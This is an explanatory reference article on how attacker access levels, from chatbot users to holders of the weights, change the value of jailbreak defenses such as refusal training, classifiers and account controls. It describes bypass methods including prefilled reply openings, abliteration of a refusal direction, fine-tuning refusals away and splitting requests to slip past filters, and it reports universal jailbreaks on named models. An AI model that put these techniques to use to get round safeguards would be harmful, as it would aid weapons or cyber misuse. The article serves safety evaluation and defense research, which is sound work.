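# How the value of jailbreak defenses depends on the attacker's access to the model

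## Access levels, types of defense, and how a defense's value is measured

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a language model to provide help its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as working instructions for a weapon. Companies that offer chatbots train their models to refuse such requests, and many add filters and account checks around the model. The value of these safeguards depends on what the attacker can do. Someone using a chat window can only write prompts, but someone who has downloaded the model can retrain it, so a safeguard that stops the first attacker may not slow the second at all.

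A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, and repeats. Its weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are set during training and determine how it computes these probabilities. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model produces while processing a request, and they differ from one request to the next. A gradient measures how much a quantity, such as the probability of a refusal, would change if each number feeding into it changed slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust weights during training, and an attacker can use them to adjust the wording of a request until a refusal becomes unlikely. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach refusal, which other people remove by the same method.

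Researchers define "jailbreak" slightly differently. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey in computer security, uses a narrow definition. The attacker transforms a harmful prompt that the model would refuse into another prompt, and succeeds if a judge finds that the reply fulfills the original request. The judge uses the original request because the transformed prompt may no longer look harmful. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also limits the word to attacks by prompt, and calls the removal of refusals by retraining "fine-tuning circumvention". A broader definition, covering any way of getting the refused help, is better for comparing access levels, because an attacker who wants a dangerous answer has no reason to care whether it came from a prompt or a retrained copy of the model. A universal jailbreak works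 on most harmful requests in a domain without being reworked for each one.

### Five levels of access

| Access level | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change | What the attacker can repeat unobserved | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies | The request | Nothing: every attempt passes through the provider | A chatbot user |
| Grey-box | Replies plus some internal signal, such as token probabilities or filter scores | The request, and sometimes the sampling settings or the opening words of the reply | Nothing | A software developer whose interface to the model exposes extra signals |
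| Hosted fine-tuning | Replies of the customized model | The request and the training examples | Nothing: the provider receives the data, trains the model and serves it | A business customizing a commercial model |
| Read-only white-box | Weights, activations and gradients | The request | The search for an attack, unless the work runs through a logged interface | An outside evaluator under supervision |
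| Full weight access | Everything in the model | Everything in the model | Everything | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one |

Most published attacks need only the access in the top row. Xu and colleagues found that most of the methods they surveyed manipulate whole prompts through the ordinary interface. This also keeps the total computation low, because each candidate prompt takes little computation and the search needs fewer candidates.

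Grey-box access helps the attacker by showing how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. An attacker who sees only the model's replies learns almost nothing from a refusal, but one who also sees token probabilities can tell which failed wording brought the model closer to compliance and search in that direction. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can also use these signals to infer details of a model's size and architecture.

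Charnock and colleagues' example of hosted fine-tuning is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The customer never holds the weights. The provider can inspect the training examples, test the customized model before serving it, and keep its filters running afterward.

Read-only white-box access is unusual among the five levels because a person who can read all the weights on their own computer can usually change them too. It is more a testing convention than a description of most real attackers, but some real cases exist. For example, an evaluator may work through an interface that exposes gradients and activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes a looser case, in which companies fine-tune a publicly released model and host the result privately. The attacker can study the public model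 in full detail, build prompts against it, and then try them on the hosted version, which the attacker cannot alter. NIST describes a broader version of this problem, in which attack strings that researchers found on open-weight models also work on closed ones.

The five levels can't all be ranked from least to most access. Full weight access includes everything above it in the table. But a customer with hosted fine-tuning can't see gradients, and someone with read-only access to the weights can't train the model, so neither kind of access includes the other.

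### What "white-box" means in different papers

Claims of robustness to "white-box attacks" often assume that the attacker can't change the model's weights. Xu and colleagues, for example, give their white-box attacker full knowledge of the parameters, gradients and architecture, but assume that the attacker can neither fine-tune the model nor supply the opening words of its reply. They reasonably set these limits to study failures that come from the model's own behavior. But a defense can pass every test under these limits without being tested against attackers who can do both once the weights are public.

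In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace the convention to earlier research on image classifiers, where the strongest attackers could read the weights but not change the model. That restriction made sense because the attacker's goal was to make the classifier err, and retraining it to make errors would prove nothing. With a language model, the attacker wants something the model knows and does not mind damaging the model to get it, so fine-tuning and even removing parts of the network become sensible attacks.

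Other papers use "white-box" to cover modifying the model as well. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as access to weights, activations and gradients, plus the ability to fine-tune. It adds a category called "de facto white-box", in which a person can run any process on the system but cannot copy its parameters. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) also counts direct intervention on the parameters as a white-box attack.

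Hosted fine-tuning causes the most confusion, because three schemes classify it differently. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, and reserve "white-box" for the ability to choose the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. In the 2024 scheme of Casper and colleagues, any fine-tuning requires at least de facto white-box access. NIST's "model control" capability covers both public fine-tuning services and openly available weights. That grouping fits NIST's purpose of listing which attacks are possible, but it hides a large practical difference, since a provider can refuse a suspicious training set, while nobody can stop someone with their own copy of the model from training on it. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in another survey, *SoK*, make the general point that malicious fine-tuning and multi-turn attacks are "distinct deployment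 threats" rather than simply stronger versions of prompting.

### Provider-side and in-weights defenses

Jailbreak defenses are either provider-side or in-weights. A provider-side defense is a safeguard that runs on the provider's systems, outside the model's weights. An in-weights defense is built into the weights, so it is copied along with them.

Xu and colleagues sort defenses into five types by when they act: filters on incoming requests, safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text a developer places ahead of every conversation), fine-tuning, interventions while the model generates its reply, and filters on the finished reply. Only fine-tuning changes the weights. The other four work only while whoever runs the model keeps them switched on, so an attacker who runs the model can switch them off. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper,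 O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that filters are valuable to release alongside open weights, since honest users may want them, but that anyone with the model can trivially disable them.

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes a white-box attacker who can modify any component of the model, run it locally and fine-tune it, typically targeting open-weight families such as Llama and Gemma. The same passage proposes placing guards before and after the model as a mitigation in both the black-box and white-box scenarios. But the white-box attacker it describes could remove those guards by deleting a few lines of code.

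Besides filtering, the provider can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse, close accounts and withdraw a model. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded over three million times a month, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues.

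In-weights defenses remain in a model after it is downloaded, but an attacker may still be able to remove them. Xu and colleagues describe safety fine-tuning as "a fundamental and durable form of robustness", but they assume that the attacker cannot fine-tune the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defense can at best make removing them onerous. If they are right, an in-weights defense on a released model should be judged by how much work it adds for the attacker.

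### Success rates, false refusals and cost

The usual measure of a defense is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Hong and colleagues argue that this rate describes the whole test rather than the attack or the defense alone. The test, in their account, includes the model, the attack, the defense, the sample of requests and the judge, each with its particular settings. Changing any of these can change the rate.

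The researchers ran 20 attacks and nine defenses on eleven models and found several ways the attack success rate can mislead. Five of the models were open-weight models they ran themselves, and six were hosted. On 20.3% of the matched requests, the open-weight models answered the plain harmful request but failed to give a harmful answer when an attack disguised it. For the hosted models, the figure was 4.2%. In some of these cases, the disguised request was too hard for the model to follow. A weak model can therefore have a low attack success rate for reasons unrelated to safety, and a defense tested on it may look better than it is.

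A defense's measured value also depends on how replies are judged. Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a second language model judge whether each attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues note that many of these judges count any reply short of a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, and that an attack can fool the judge along with the target. They also describe a defense that would score perfectly because it runs the judge internally and blocks whatever the judge would flag. In tests by Hong and colleagues, one defense appeared to help or hurt depending on which judge scored the same replies.

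A defense's measured value also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 7% for a single attempt and 99.9% for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because some targets may resist every attempt and attackers learn as they go. Still, the same safeguard could have very different success rates depending on the number of attempts, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without that number.

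A defense's value also depends on its false refusals, the harmless requests it blocks. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Hong and colleagues tested a filter that replaces any reply containing a phrase from a fixed list. It cut harmful answers substantially but also spoiled a good part of the model's ordinary work. A defense's score against attacks is therefore meaningful only alongside its false refusal rate, measured at the same settings.

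The burden on the attacker is harder to measure than either rate because it includes requests to the model, computation, money, skill, time, and the risk of losing an account or attracting the police. Figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) imply that one well-known gradient-guided method uses 256,000 queries to the target model to produce a single attack string, while a person with a good idea may need a few dozen messages. An earlier paper, *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared attacks under a fixed budget of arithmetic operations and a limit on how unnatural the text could look. Under both constraints, even the best attack struggled to exceed a 40% success rate against safety-trained models. That figure shouldn't be taken as a current ceiling, but the comparison shows how much a budget can change the ranking of attacks.

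Access also affects how often attackers must repeat their work. Attackers who go through a provider have to keep sending requests and risking detection, and a patch may force them to start over. An attacker with the weights does most of the work once, by retraining the model. After that, each further answer takes only the electricity to run the model, and the attacker can share the altered copy with other people, who only need to download it. A defense that takes the first attacker a month to remove may therefore create no extra work for later users. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are already in circulation.

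### Assuming the attacker knows the design

Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that a system should not depend on secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it "without causing trouble". All the security should rest in the key. Claude Shannon later put it more briefly: "the enemy knows the system". Designers don't have to publish a design, but they should work as if it were already public, because secrets get out and a key is far easier to replace than a whole system.

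For jailbreak defenses, the principle means testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense. Testing against a stored list of old jailbreaks measures only whether the defense stops attacks designed for other targets. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defenses, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

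Knowing a defense's design is different from having access to the model, though some papers merge the two. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks against AI agents, defines a white-box adversary as one with access to model internals or to information about the defense. Separating the two is more useful, because a chatbot user who has read the provider's technical report knows the design but still has only black-box access. It is fair to assume that attackers at all five levels know how the defense works and differ only in their access to the model.

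The analogy with ciphers breaks down for released models because they have no key. The attacker has every number the defense depends on, and the developer can't replace any of them. A provider that hosts its model can hold something like a key, such as the exact thresholds of a filter, and change it overnight.

### A measure of value

Cost, access and adaptive attacks can go into one simple measure. It is this reference's own and comes from no published source. Let C be the cost of the cheapest successful attack open to an attacker at access level a. The value of a defense d at that level is

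V(d | a) = C(with d, a) − C(without d, a).

"Successful" needs a fixed standard, such as harmful answers to most requests in a domain, and the cost needs a single unit, such as money or hours of skilled work. The closest published measure to V is the "defense gain" of Hong and colleagues, which is the attack success rate without the defense minus the rate with it. Defense gain holds the attack fixed, whereas V allows the attacker to switch to the lowest-cost attack once the defense is in place, as a real attacker would.

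Suppose an attacker who moves from level a to a higher level b keeps every option that was available at a. C is the minimum over the attacker's options, and adding options cannot raise the minimum, so C cannot rise with access. The assumption can fail, because an evaluator who works under audit logs and a confidentiality agreement has deeper access than an anonymous chatbot user but much less freedom to misuse it. The assumption also gives no ranking between hosted fine-tuning and read-only white-box access, since neither includes the other.

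V, by contrast, can rise or fall as access grows, because it is the difference between two amounts of work that each fall or stay level. In an invented example, jailbreaking an undefended model by prompt takes 10 hours of work, and retraining it to drop its refusals takes 2. Anyone can use the prompt attack, but retraining requires access to the weights.

| Defense | C, black-box | V, black-box | C, full weight access | V, full weight access |
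|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 2 | – |
| Provider's filter, raising the prompt attack to 100 hours | 100 | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| Firmer refusals in the weights, raising the prompt attack to 50 hours | 50 | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Resistance to retraining, raising that attack to 200 hours | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Firmer refusals and resistance to retraining together | 50 | 40 | 50 | 48 |

In every row, C stays the same or falls as access increases from black-box to full weights. V does rise for resistance to retraining, which adds nothing against an attacker who can only send prompts but adds 8 hours against one who has the weights. The defense makes retraining take 198 hours longer, but it adds only 8 hours overall because the attacker goes back to prompts instead.

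In the last row, where the attacker has the weights, firmer refusals alone are worth 0 and resistance to retraining alone is worth 8, but together they are worth 48. Each blocks the route an attacker would use to get around the other. The value of a combination is therefore not the sum of the values of its defenses, and a developer who tests defenses one at a time and discards those that score zero may discard half of a good combination.

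Nobody can observe C directly. Testers may miss the attack with the lowest C, so every measured C is an upper limit on the true one. The overestimate is usually larger with a new defense than without it, because many people have attacked undefended models for years and the low-C attacks on them are widely known, while the defense may have been tested only by its inventors for a few weeks. The measured V is then too high. The main way to reduce this error is through adaptive attacks by people who want the defense to fail.

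Nasr and colleagues would go further and judge a defense only by whether an attacker with a large computing budget can break it, whatever the attack costs. They warn against calling a defense secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. That seems right as a standard for security, but it is less helpful for choosing between imperfect defenses, because needing a day on a cluster is a real obstacle for a lone amateur, though trivial for a well-funded group.

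## Refusal training

Refusal training is the most common in-weights defense. After its main training, a language model has only learned to continue text, and it often continues a harmful question by answering it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, while the chat version, which Meta had trained to refuse, gave almost none.

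### How developers teach a model to refuse

Developers usually combine two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, people write refusals to a set of harmful requests, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. For a request x and a refusal made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gives to each token, given the request and the tokens before it. Lowering this sum makes the written refusal more likely, token by token.

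In preference training, people or another model pick the better of two replies to the same request. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one form of this training, uses these choices to train a reward model that scores replies. The chat model then generates replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization, another form, uses no reward model and directly raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Developers also include harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse everything.

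Both methods change how the model responds to a harmful request but leave most of its knowledge in place. They also cover only the kinds of request the developer chose to include. According to NIST, US and British government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, allowed help with developing software exploits. An attacker who wanted that help apparently didn't need a jailbreak.

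### Refusals depend on the first few words

Trained refusals tend to begin the same way. Qi and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-2-7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions. When they forced the version without safety training to begin its replies with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. That version had not been trained to refuse, but in ordinary text an apology is seldom followed by the requested instructions.

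The researchers also compared the two versions' token probabilities at each position in a harmful answer, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mainly changed how replies begin.

A little arithmetic shows why this is a weakness. The probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is a product:

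π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁).

Refusal training can bring the probability of a harmful reply close to zero by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.001, and the rest of the reply has a probability of 0.9 once that token is in place. The full reply then has a probability of 0.0009. But if the attacker supplies the first token, the probability of the rest is still 0.9.

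Both training methods allow this shortcut. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then stop. In reward training, the reward model scores the chat model's own replies. Once those replies nearly always open with a refusal, training has almost no harmful openings left to penalize.

### The refusal direction

A second finding concerns the model's activations, which at each layer form a list of thousands of numbers for each token. Researchers treat this list as a point in space, so a fixed pattern of change across the numbers is a direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations separately over harmful and harmless instructions and took the difference between the two averages as the model's "refusal direction".

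"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each model's activations that controls refusal. Removing the part of the activations that lay along this direction made the models answer many of the harmful requests they had refused before. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

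*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes two corrections from 2025 to the earlier account of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a similar signal partway through harmful replies that became clearer as the replies continued.

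In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven sets of refusals. Some were refusals of harmful requests, and others were refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The sets had different directions, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for several of the other kinds. A single direction computed from all eleven sets suppressed refusals broadly.

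Refusal has more internal structure than the 2024 result suggested, but in the three models Joad and colleagues tested, an attacker could still suppress most refusals by removing one direction.

### Attackers who can only write prompts

A model that refuses every direct request can still comply when an attacker uses a jailbreak prompt. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for the research organization FAR.AI. The model refused all direct requests for help with terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers then tried a prompt shared on social media for jailbreaking an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on 100% of the requests. They estimated that the attack took about 15 minutes of effort. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability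 in biology, chemistry and coding.

DeepSeek's refusals delayed an attacker who knew where to look by about 15 minutes. Some hosted models are much harder to jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the four models tested, the cost varied more than a hundredfold. But hosted models usually have filters as well, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the protection comes from refusal training.

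The strength of trained refusals also depends on text unrelated to safety. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked seven older open-weight models with three methods, then repeated the attacks after giving each model a personality through its system prompt. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. A personality could also make an attack less successful, and one reduced an attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%.

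In the same study, 15 role prompts of the kind that users share with each other changed a 14% success rate by anywhere from −10 to +50 percentage points. A developer who measures refusals only under the default system prompt may therefore get a result that doesn't apply to most products that other companies build on the model.

### Attackers who see probabilities, control the opening or read gradients

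Park and colleagues found the largest change with a grey-box attack, which uses token probabilities to guide the search for a working prompt. It succeeded against Llama-2-7B 2% of the time under the default system prompt and 58% of the time under one of the personalities. The attackers had prepared their prompts under the default, so the increase required no further searching. The position of a model's activations along a refusal-related direction strongly predicted whether an attack would succeed.

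Some providers let customers write the opening words of the model's reply. This helps developers control the reply's format, but it also gives attackers control of the part that refusal training affects most. When Qi and colleagues began the reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

An attacker with read-only white-box access can get a similar result without writing any of the reply, by using gradients to find a string that makes a compliant opening more likely. Arditi and colleagues found some evidence that such strings work by weakening the refusal direction. They report that strings optimized separately for each request succeeded 34.5% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 79.5% on Qwen 7B, compared with 20.0% and 73.3% for strings that weren't tailored to each request.

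If refusals fail because they are shallow, training a model to refuse later in a reply as well should help. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples in which a reply begins with part of a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal, a pattern almost absent from ordinary conversations. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on these examples, adding harmless requests to preserve its normal behavior, and then repeated the attacks.

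| Attack on Llama-2-7B's chat version | Access needed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of the reply | Grey-box | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens of the reply | Grey-box | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varying the sampling settings | Grey-box | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Gradient-guided prompts | Read-only white-box | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The training made the model slightly less helpful. On a standard helpfulness test, its win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Resistance improved most against the attack that most resembled the training examples and least against gradient-guided prompts, which can adapt to the new model. The attacks were fairly standard, so an attacker who knew about the training might do better.

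*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses preference training in stages to make refusals deeper. The method made harmful tokens less likely throughout the reply, and its total effect was about three times that of ordinary direct preference optimization. The average effect between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also better resisted attackers who control the opening of the reply.

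### FAR.AI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Qi and colleagues published their method for deepening refusals in 2024, but attackers can still bypass the refusals of some of the most capable open-weight models by writing the opening of the model's reply. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports FAR.AI's test of a new model from Moonshot. The testers asked the model for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its reply.

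The testers used the same short text for every request, and it worked in every domain they tried, so it is a universal jailbreak that takes almost no extra work for each new request. The 99.4% is the highest rate they found, not an average, and it measures how often the model complied, not how dangerous its help was. The two can differ because Moonshot had also reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

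The result fits the 2024 account of shallow refusals but doesn't prove it. The testers supplied a few lines of text, not just a word or two, and those lines may have influenced the model in ways other than getting it past the first tokens.

A company that hosts a model can stop customers from writing the opening of the model's reply, but nobody can stop a person who runs their own copy from doing so. The model generates each token of a reply from the tokens before it, and its weights don't record whether the model or a person wrote those earlier tokens.

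Blocking only attacks that control the opening of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's responses wouldn't have helped much, because an attacker would have used the public prompt anyway. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine succeeded on 99.6% of requests by controlling the opening, but they estimated that this would take an attacker 150 minutes, ten times as long as using the prompt.

### Removing refusals from the weights

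An attacker with full access to the weights can remove the model's refusals. Abliteration does this by editing the weights to permanently remove the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues point out that it needs neither a training run nor any examples of harmful answers. On a set of 159 harmful requests, it succeeded 79.9% of the time against Llama-2-7B. The rate was only 22.6% with Meta's default system prompt, which contains safety instructions, but someone who runs the model can delete that prompt.

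The largest model in that study had 72 billion parameters, while Moonshot places Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, so the published experiments leave some doubt about how cleanly the method works on the biggest models. There is less doubt that people can remove refusals from recent models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Anthropic removed the safety restrictions of GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model, and found that it then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

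Fine-tuning is the older way to remove refusals, and it also works through some hosted services. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. This fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of the reply the most, as safety training had. The deeper refusals described above slowed the attack in several cases but didn't stop it. Other researchers have since tried to train models specifically to resist the removal of refusals.

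Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, even when nobody intends it. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on three harmless tasks. It gave harmful answers to 23.4% of harmful instructions after learning to summarize conversations, 15.4% after training on database queries, and 3.3% after training on school mathematics. A Gemma model of about the same size barely changed, staying below 3% on all three tasks. The damage depends on both the model and the data, so a company can't assume that a harmless training set will leave refusals intact.

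### One removal serves many users

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of removing the refusals themselves. Stokel-Walker, writing for the news site Transformer in November 2026, reported that Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July. In May, the US public radio station WYSU (2026) had reported over 6,000 abliterated models there, up from about 600 in 2024. These counts are based on the models' labels and don't measure how well each model works, and many of the models may be versions of the same original.

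Once one person removes a model's refusals and shares the altered copy, anyone who can find and download it can use it. Free tools such as Heretic have made removing refusals easier.

Cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models, according to earlier research cited in the 2025 study *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Many other people want these models for legitimate purposes, including security work and fiction.

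Hosting platforms can make stripped models harder to find. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker advertised it for offensive hacking. But Stokel-Walker found other stripped models from the same maker still available, including another version of GLM-5.3. Taking a file down also doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### What refusals still do after release

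Refusals still work against people who aren't trying to get around them. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with none. In Park and colleagues' tests, direct requests failed under every personality, including those that made jailbreaks much more successful. Someone who asks for something dangerous on impulse and gives up when refused gets no help from the original versions of these models.

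Refusals also prevent accidents. A company that builds a homework helper on an open-weight model doesn't want the helper to explain how to make a weapon, so it has no reason to remove the model's refusals. Thinking Machines, the AI company behind the open-weight model Inkling, warns in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* against treating refusals as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release, because users can train them away. It still had outside testers check how Inkling responds to people at risk of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These users are unlikely to seek out an altered copy of the model, so its default behavior matters a great deal to them.

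Fine-tuning an open-weight model or changing its system prompt can weaken its refusals without anyone noticing. Companies that fine-tune such a model for their own product should therefore test its refusals again afterward, with the system prompt they plan to use.

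## Filters and account controls run by the provider

A company that hosts its own model can check every request and reply with separate programs. An attacker who talks the model out of refusing still has to get past those checks. After a researcher shared what looked like dangerous output from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals doesn't switch off the filters, according to SecurityWeek. The company also found that some of the output hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information that was already public.

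### One request through a guarded service

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a service step by step. Suppose someone asks GPT-6 Astra to troubleshoot an experiment with a respiratory virus, which is ordinary work for some scientists but could also help a person make a weapon. A fast classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, checks whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. This conversation concerns biology, so the service runs a slower check on it. Most conversations concern none of these subjects and skip the slower check.

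Meanwhile the model begins its reply, unless its training leads it to refuse. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's activations. If these detect a pattern typical of harmful content, the service stops sending text to the user while a slower check examines what the model has written. This check uses a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's safety rules, to compare the reply with a list of threats. If the reply falls into a high-risk category, the service blocks the rest of it. Otherwise the service resumes sending the text.

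The provider also needs records, because a harmful project can consist of many requests that each look harmless. OpenAI's list of threats includes work that an attacker splits across sessions, accounts and products. According to thezvi's blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic requires customers to accept 30-day data retention to use Fable 5.

When an account collects enough warnings, OpenAI reviews it more closely, sometimes with human reviewers. OpenAI may then monitor the account more heavily, apply stricter refusals, block access to advanced biology or hacking capabilities, or ban the user.

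### Classifiers trained from written rules

The best documented filters of this kind are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025. The "constitution" is a written list of what the filters should allow and block, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model uses the list to write many example conversations of both kinds, and the developers train the classifiers on them. The developers don't have to collect real conversations about building weapons, which are rare, and they can change the rules by editing the list and generating new examples.

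The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the request before the model answered, and the other checked only the reply, as the model produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of customers' requests. The added computation and refusals limited its use in practice.

The Anthropic team also found a weakness in dividing the work between two classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the first classifier did not block it. They could also get the model to word its reply so that it looked harmful only when read with the request, which the second classifier did not receive.

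Disguises like these also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The researchers were more worried than reassured by these results, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Reading the request and the reply together

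The first improvement in Constitutional Classifiers++ is an exchange classifier. It reads the request, then reads the reply in small batches as the model writes it, always with the whole conversation as context. The researchers reused the existing request classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, without training a new one. The filter needed about 50% more compute than the 2025 design because a larger model now read every reply.

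To cut the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier reads everything and passes on anything suspicious. It can afford to be too suspicious, because a false alarm at this stage leads to a second look and not to a refusal. The average cost per exchange is

c₁ + p × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the first and second classifiers and p is the share of traffic that reaches the second. In the researchers' version, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second costs 1 unit, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, of which the first stage accounts for 77%. Any further saving had to come mainly from the first stage.

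### Probes on the model's activations

The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activations by a learned weight and sums the results into a harmfulness score. The model already computes these activations to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe that reads every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

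Training a probe to judge a reply while the model is still writing it is hard because each training conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. A probe trained to call those early tokens harmful will raise false alarms on harmless conversations that begin the same way.

To prevent this, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word couldn't trigger it. They also made training depend mostly on the tokens where the probe's score for harm was highest. Training then penalized the probe heavily for a high score in an innocent conversation, but only slightly for a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful one.

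The attack success rate against the best probe was about 1.4% on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information. The probe did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had written these attempts against other safeguards, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would stop an attack designed for it.

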